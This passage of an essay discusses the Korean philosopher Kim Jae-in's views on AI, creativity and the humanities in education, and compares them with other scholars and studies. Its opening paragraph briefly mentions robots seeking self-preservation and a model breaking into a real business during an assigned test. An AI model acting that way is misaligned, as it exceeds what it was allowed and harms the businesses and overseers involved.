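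Kim Ki-hyeon goes further on risk than Kim Jae-in does in his slides. He thinks engineers will eventually build self-regulating robots that aim to preserve themselves, and that these robots could be disastrous because they would have no moral sense. But he sees no problem with robots that do only what people tell them, as long as people use them ethically. That looks too optimistic if a model can break into a real business while carrying out a test that people assigned in good faith.

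Park Chan-kook, also a philosopher at Seoul National University, shares Kim Jae-in's suspicion that the debate starts from the wrong question. *인간과 인공지능의 미래* ("The future of human being and artificial intelligence"; Park, 2018) accepts the criticism that people arguing over strong and weak AI measure machines against humans without noticing it. Park wants to recognise an essential difference between humans and machines, and he criticises the materialist metaphysics he sees behind the view that they are basically the same. Kim cannot easily agree with this, because his own work on Deleuze and Marx treats human beings as results of material processes.

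If Park is right about the difference, strong AI looks hopeless, but superintelligence does not, because Park also argues that AI research can achieve more by engineering information processing than by imitating human intelligence.

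## Generative AI, education and the expanded humanities

In 2023 Kim turned from programs that play games to programs that write and draw. In the subtitle of his book that year, *AI 빅뱅*, he promised a renaissance of the humanities. He explained his reasoning in a lecture in Seoul on 2 March and a talk at the Global HR Forum in November. The Korean site ppss.kr published the second half of the lecture. He may argue some of these points more carefully in his books.

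### Generating and creating

Kim was not impressed by ChatGPT's summaries. When he gave it a newspaper article of about 5,000 words, it returned some ten lines that named the topics but conveyed little of the content. He concluded that such a summary, like the abstract of an academic paper, helps a reader decide whether to read the full text.

This complaint is now dated, because three years later the worry was that summaries added material that wasn't in the source. In *AGI시대의 도래, 대학교육의 역할을 다시 묻는다* ("The AGI era arrives: asking again about the role of university education"), Kim Jin-hyung (2026), an emeritus professor of computing at KAIST, cites a test on 7,700 articles in which AI models invented facts in about 10% of their summaries. Kim Jin-hyung adds that models built for reasoning did worse because they tried to offer insight.

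On whether ChatGPT understands language, Kim Jae-in is more generous than his remark about tools suggests. He told his March audience that he finds Turing more realistic than Searle, as he had argued in his 2017 book. Suppose that a third of the people in a room are finely made robots, a third are aliens in disguise and a third are Koreans, all chatting in Korean. Nobody could tell them apart by talking to them, and nobody can enter another person's head to check. Kim infers that conversation is the only test we have, and that by Turing's test we must say ChatGPT understands language and thinks like a human. (He slightly misremembers the test. Turing predicted that judges would make the right identification no more than 70% of the time, not that they would be 70% sure the machine was human.)

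Having conceded this much, Kim needs another way to distinguish human thought. He pictures knowledge as a territory whose crowded centre, which he compares to stagnant water, holds whatever people have repeated most often. Further out are the rare cases that people learn only through long study or experience. ChatGPT does well near the centre and badly further out, and Kim thinks this is why people call it amazing on subjects they don't know and stupid on their own. He could catch one of its errors because he knew that Socrates wrote nothing. Humans, however, keep going beyond what they have inherited and add what they find to shared knowledge. Kim takes from Nietzsche the idea that humans are beings who overcome themselves, and suggests that "thinking" and "understanding" really mean this activity.

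In the November slides, Kim lists generating (생성) and creating (창작) as areas that generative AI now challenges, but he defines neither. The March lecture suggests that generating would mean producing more of what the stock already contains, and creating would mean adding something that takes people a step beyond it.

Pictures in Kim's own slides show how hard this line is to draw. One set shows armchairs shaped like avocados, and another image shows a cat looking out over a sea of fog in the manner of the painter Caspar David Friedrich. Neither was a common sight before image generators. Kim distinguishes two ways of leaving the average, being merely odd and making a leap, and he can reply that an avocado armchair is merely odd. But a viewer can't always tell the two apart by looking, and people may take years to decide. The distinction therefore doesn't guarantee that a machine will never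 make a leap.

Kim's definition also makes thinking rare. People filling in a tax return or planning a journey are plainly thinking, but few of them are adding to human knowledge. The definition works better as an account of the kind of thinking he values most.

### Why he expects a revival

If software can produce competent work cheaply, people who can judge that work become more valuable. Kim borrows a comparison from Min Kyung-jin, a fellow editor of a web magazine, who likens AI to an architect and says we need building inspectors. For Kim, the inspector's skill is connoisseurship, an eye for nuances that only someone who knows the field will notice, and he wants education to develop it.

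Software can also do some of the inspecting. Kim Jin-hyung recommends having several models check one another's answers, because models trained on different data are more likely to catch one another's mistakes. This helps with factual errors, but it is less clear how it would help with an accurate but dull essay, where the reader first has to decide what makes an essay worth reading.

In January 2023 the linguist Noam Chomsky called ChatGPT "high-tech plagiarism", and South Korean professors spent the following weeks discussing bans, supervised writing and disclosure rules. Kim Jae-in thought it pathetic that plagiarism was their first concern. He wanted them to ask why they set essays at all. In his view, students train their thinking by collecting material, condensing it and working their own ideas into it, and this matters much more than the finished essay. He suspected that some professors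 feared AI because they doubted they could spot its mistakes and did not know what they should be teaching.

An experiment in mathematics supports Kim's point about training. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practice sessions with a standard chatbot, with a chatbot that gave hints prepared with teachers' help, or with only their books and notes. Compared with the last group, practice grades were 48% higher with the standard chatbot and 127% higher with the hints. But in an exam without AI, students who had used the standard chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used neither, while the version with hints largely avoided this harm. Two years earlier, Kim had described this danger of students handing in better work while learning less, though essays may differ from algebra.

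*AI 시대에 철학이 뜬다?* ("Is philosophy on the rise in the age of AI?"; Newsis, 2026) also reports signs of the revival itself. In October, books by Seneca and Schopenhauer were on the bestseller shelves of a large Seoul bookshop. Philosophy places awarded by essay exam at 15 major universities drew more than 100 applicants per place. Hanyang University had 270 per place, and the ratio had risen by 37.5% in a year.

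Those ratios may mislead, because a department with few places can have a high ratio with fairly few applicants, and Newsis gives no figures for other subjects. The customers in the bookshop mostly wanted help with their own lives. One had used AI to prepare for job interviews and felt that it could not tell them how to live. Kim thinks the humanities should deal with the meaning of life, but he wants people to study much more than Seneca.

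### The new liberal arts

Koreans usually group the humanities as literature, history and philosophy. Kim told the Global HR Forum that people need not be attached to this grouping because it is recent. He said that Nishi Amane, a scholar in nineteenth-century Japan, coined the words for "literature" and "philosophy". He is right about philosophy, but the word for literature appears in the *Analects* of Confucius and took on its modern meaning much later. The age of a label is also weak evidence about whether the subjects under it belong together.

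Kim looks back to the medieval liberal arts, which taught grammar, logic and rhetoric alongside arithmetic, geometry, music and astronomy. He mainly criticizes what he calls "subtractive" education, in which schools do not teach mathematics and science to humanities students. South Korean high schools long divided pupils into humanities and science tracks. A curriculum that took effect in 2018 formally merged the two, but pupils can still reproduce much of the division through the subjects they choose.

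Kim's proposed replacement is the expanded humanities, whose core skill is expanded literacy. He argues that the humanities used to teach the skill everyone needed, command of language, but that people now also need to read mathematics, science, technology, art and digital media, which he treats as further languages. Someone who has learned to learn in this way can retrain when a job disappears, which matters most in the years before new jobs replace the old ones. Specialists who share some of these languages can also work together. Kim notes that employers already ask for critical thinking and the ability to pose the right question, but he insists that the humanities are useful for living before they are useful for business.

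Kim does not say in the slides what students should give up to make time for the mathematics. This matters because the inspector he describes needs deep knowledge of a subject. Kim could spot the mistake about Socrates because he had specialised in philosophy, and a year of studying many subjects would not have been enough. Students could gain both breadth and depth if expanded literacy were a foundation for later specialisation. Kim seems to see it this way, since he hopes experts will use it as a common language.

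Another difficulty is Kim's claim, made in March 2023, that writing builds the mind's muscle and stamina, which implies that exercise in one subject makes a person stronger in others. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike tested a similar belief in 1924, when many teachers held that Latin and geometry trained the mind in general. He compared a year's gains on reasoning tests among thousands of high-school pupils taking different subjects and found that the choice of subject made little difference. Kim's case for mathematics is therefore safer if it rests on the subject's usefulness.

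He also gives this education a political task, since he expects philosophy to supply the brake and steering wheel that technology lacks. Philosophy can help people decide where they want to go, but stopping a company or a government takes someone with the power to do it, such as a regulator or a court. Kim may well accept this, since he wants the humanities to keep up with politics and diplomacy, but the slides describe a curriculum and don't mention an institution with that power.

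### Does AI only amplify ability?

Kim ended the March 2023 lecture with a line from Winston Churchill's 1924 speech to architects, that we shape our buildings and then they shape us. He thinks people and technology shape each other in the same way. He hoped then that education could steer this process so that AI would improve people. By 2026, in "The Deskill Generation", he was instead warning about lost abilities.

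That June he told Edaily that AI only amplifies existing abilities. The interview's headline contains the word *ttalkkak*, the sound of a mouse click, which Koreans use as slang for getting a result without effort. Kim instead recommended "muscles of thought", a phrase close to one he had used about essays three years before.

Taken literally, amplification means that AI multiplies everyone's output by the same factor, which is greater than 1. If one customer-support worker resolves two problems an hour and another resolves three, an AI system that amplifies both by 15% raises their rates to 2.3 and 3.45. The gap between them grows from 1 to 1.15, and a worker who could resolve none without AI would still resolve none with it.

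By contrast, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found in *Generative AI at Work* (2025) that an AI assistant helped weaker workers most. They studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company, where the assistant suggested replies during text chats with customers. The company introduced it in stages, so they could compare agents who had it with agents who did not have it yet. On average, agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour. The less skilled and less experienced gained about 30%, while the best and most experienced gained a little speed and lost a little quality. In the example above, the weaker worker would rise to 2.6 and the stronger would stay near 3, so the gap would shrink to about 0.4.

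The assistant had learned from past conversations which replies worked, and it passed on to newcomers what the best agents did. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not. When the software broke down, agents who had used it still worked faster than before they had it, so they had apparently learned from it. This counts against Kim's claim. The AI drew on a common stock in the sense that the company already had the know-how, but it was new to the agents who acquired it.

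Kim's distinction between the centre and the edge fits the results better. The gains were largest on moderately rare problems, which a single agent seldom meets but which came up often enough for the system to learn from. A newcomer reaches the edge of what is familiar much sooner than the software does.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) gives Kim more support. It reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kim would predict this result if the novices lacked the practical skill that the models' advice could amplify.

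But only four or five people in each group finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, for example, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more.

The two studies are compatible because the jobs differ. A support agent can send a suggested reply almost unchanged, but a novice in a laboratory still has to handle the pipette. AI can make up for a missing ability when its output is most of the job, and it helps less when people lack the skills to carry out its advice. Whether people also learn seems to depend on how they use it. The support agents kept some of their gains without the software, but the Turkish students who could ask a chatbot for answers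 did worse without it. Kim's warning about lost skills fits the students better than the agents.

### Other Korean proposals

Kim Jin-hyung, who ran an AI laboratory at KAIST from 1985 to 2014, uses Kim Jae-in's vocabulary to reach opposite conclusions. He says generative AI creates (창작) new things, and gives as examples a poem and a television melodrama plot that ChatGPT wrote on request. He expects AI to develop from a tool into an agent and then a companion. He calls an AI agent a subject (주체), a word Kim Jae-in refuses to apply to tools, because it plans and carries out a task on its own once someone has given it a final goal. Since someone else still supplies the goal, the two men disagree only about what to call the machine.

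They also agree on much of what schools should value. Kim Jin-hyung thinks calculation and memorising are becoming less valuable, while defining problems, judging and taking responsibility are becoming more so. He writes that AI can offer options but cannot decide.

Kim Jae-in and Kim Jin-hyung disagree about classroom practice. In one of Kim Jin-hyung's sample exercises, on why cities are hotter than the countryside, students use GPT to set out the causes and main variables. They then simulate how the heat spreads, and use GPT again to summarise the results and draft a policy proposal. On Kim Jae-in's account of writing, these students have left to GPT the collecting, condensing and composing that would have trained them. Kim Jin-hyung would grade them on their design and on how well they explain their reasons, which may recover some of the training. The Turkish experiment suggests an easy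 improvement: GPT could give hints at those stages and leave the drafting to the students.

*Writing and Creativity in the Era of Generative AI* (Lee, 2025) is more hopeful about writing with AI. Gilsan Lee, a professor at Kyungnam University, argues from his own teaching that ChatGPT can actively support students' creativity, provided they see themselves as the masters and their teachers encourage them to. One teacher's experience is weak evidence, but his condition is close to Kim Jae-in's view that the person must remain in charge.

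In *AI sapiens era is inevitable, and education will determine its future*, Nam (2026) reports that Choi Jae-boong, a professor of mechanical engineering at Sungkyunkwan University, believes humans are evolving into "AI sapiens" and that education will shape the result. *Humanities Manifesto in the Age of Generative AI* (2023) calls for a "post-human" humanities, arguing that the future will depend on how people and machines work together and that humans will no longer play the leading part. Although Kim wrote his dissertation on non-humanist ontology and accepts that technology shapes people, he asked the Global HR Forum what kind of human being education should raise.
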